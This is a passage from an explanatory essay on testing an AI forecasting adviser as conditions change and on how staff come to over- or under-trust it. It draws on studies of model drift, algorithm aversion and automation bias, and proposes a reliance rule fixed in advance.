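An unchanged adviser still needs testing, because the setting may change. *Validation is not enough* argues that hospital conditions rarely stay as they were when researchers tested a model, since record-keeping, software and treatment all change. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. Researchers updated one version of a model after harmful changes in its data, and it did better during COVID-19 than a version they left alone. The reported AUROC gap was 0.44, so the unchanged version scored at most 0.56. The article adds that this result doesn't justify constant updating without controls on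 each change.

The agency should also restart the count at intervals, because old successes can hide a new failure. Suppose the adviser gives each of a series of independent events an 80% chance, the baseline is 50%, and a change in the district means that they now happen only half the time. A ratio that starts at 1 takes about 15 questions on average to fall to 1 to 20. One that had already reached 400 to 1 in the adviser's favour would take more than 40, by which time August might be over. The agency can avoid this delay by starting a fresh count each month, or by running a short extra trial whenever the developer updates the model, a data source changes, or something happens that would alter the district, such as the merchant in the lowlands going bankrupt.

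### How people respond to a visible record

Staff who see an AI adviser make wrong predictions during a trial may react to the errors too strongly. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five experiments in which participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their own pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

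This is worrying for the agency because even an excellent adviser will make some predictions that turn out wrong. If it correctly gives an 80% chance to each of ten independent events, there is an 89% chance that at least one won't happen and a 32% chance that three or more won't. A head of agency who remembers the truck stranded at the bridge might drop an adviser whose probabilities were correct.

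People who haven't seen an algorithm fail can favour its advice. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. Experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate.

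Those experiments used simple numerical estimates, and staff may respond differently to an adviser that explains itself in fluent prose. The newer medical studies show several signs that people rely on AI too much. One study in El Arab and colleagues' review found that AI help improved the reading of brain scans on average but also led readers to change some correct answers to wrong ones. Another documented a probable case of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough.

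After their silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff review 20 patients' notes, some with the AI system's suggestions and some without, in random order. The suggestions cut the median time per note from about seven minutes to four. The odds of getting a whole answer right rose by 45%, although the plausible range was 1% to 108%.

The clearest change was that the staff agreed with each other more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement about the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85. But the accuracy of the severity grades did not improve significantly (p = 0.791). The most likely explanation is that people were adopting the same suggestions, whether or not the suggestions were right. If three of the agency's staff consult the adviser and all favour the town, the head should not count that as three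 independent opinions.

None of these medical studies measured how people's reliance changed after they saw a scored record of the adviser's forecasts, so it is uncertain whether the agency's staff would trust it too little or too much. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated AI answers to medical questions knowing which model had written each one, then rated answers to other questions without knowing the source. The agency could similarly keep reputations out of some judgements by having staff compare the adviser's delivery plans with the dispatcher's before learning who wrote each plan.

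A reliance rule fixed in advance may help against both errors. When the adviser's forecast is 80% and the baseline's is 50%, a miss cancels about two hits, however noticeable the miss was. The rule also stops an enthusiast from explaining away a bad result.

The head might still abandon the rule after a painful failure. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in later experiments that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. The agency could allow similar adjustments by letting the head depart from the rule for up to a tenth of the stock. Anyone who wants a larger departure should have to give a reason that doesn't depend on the last failure, such as an error in the roads office's log.
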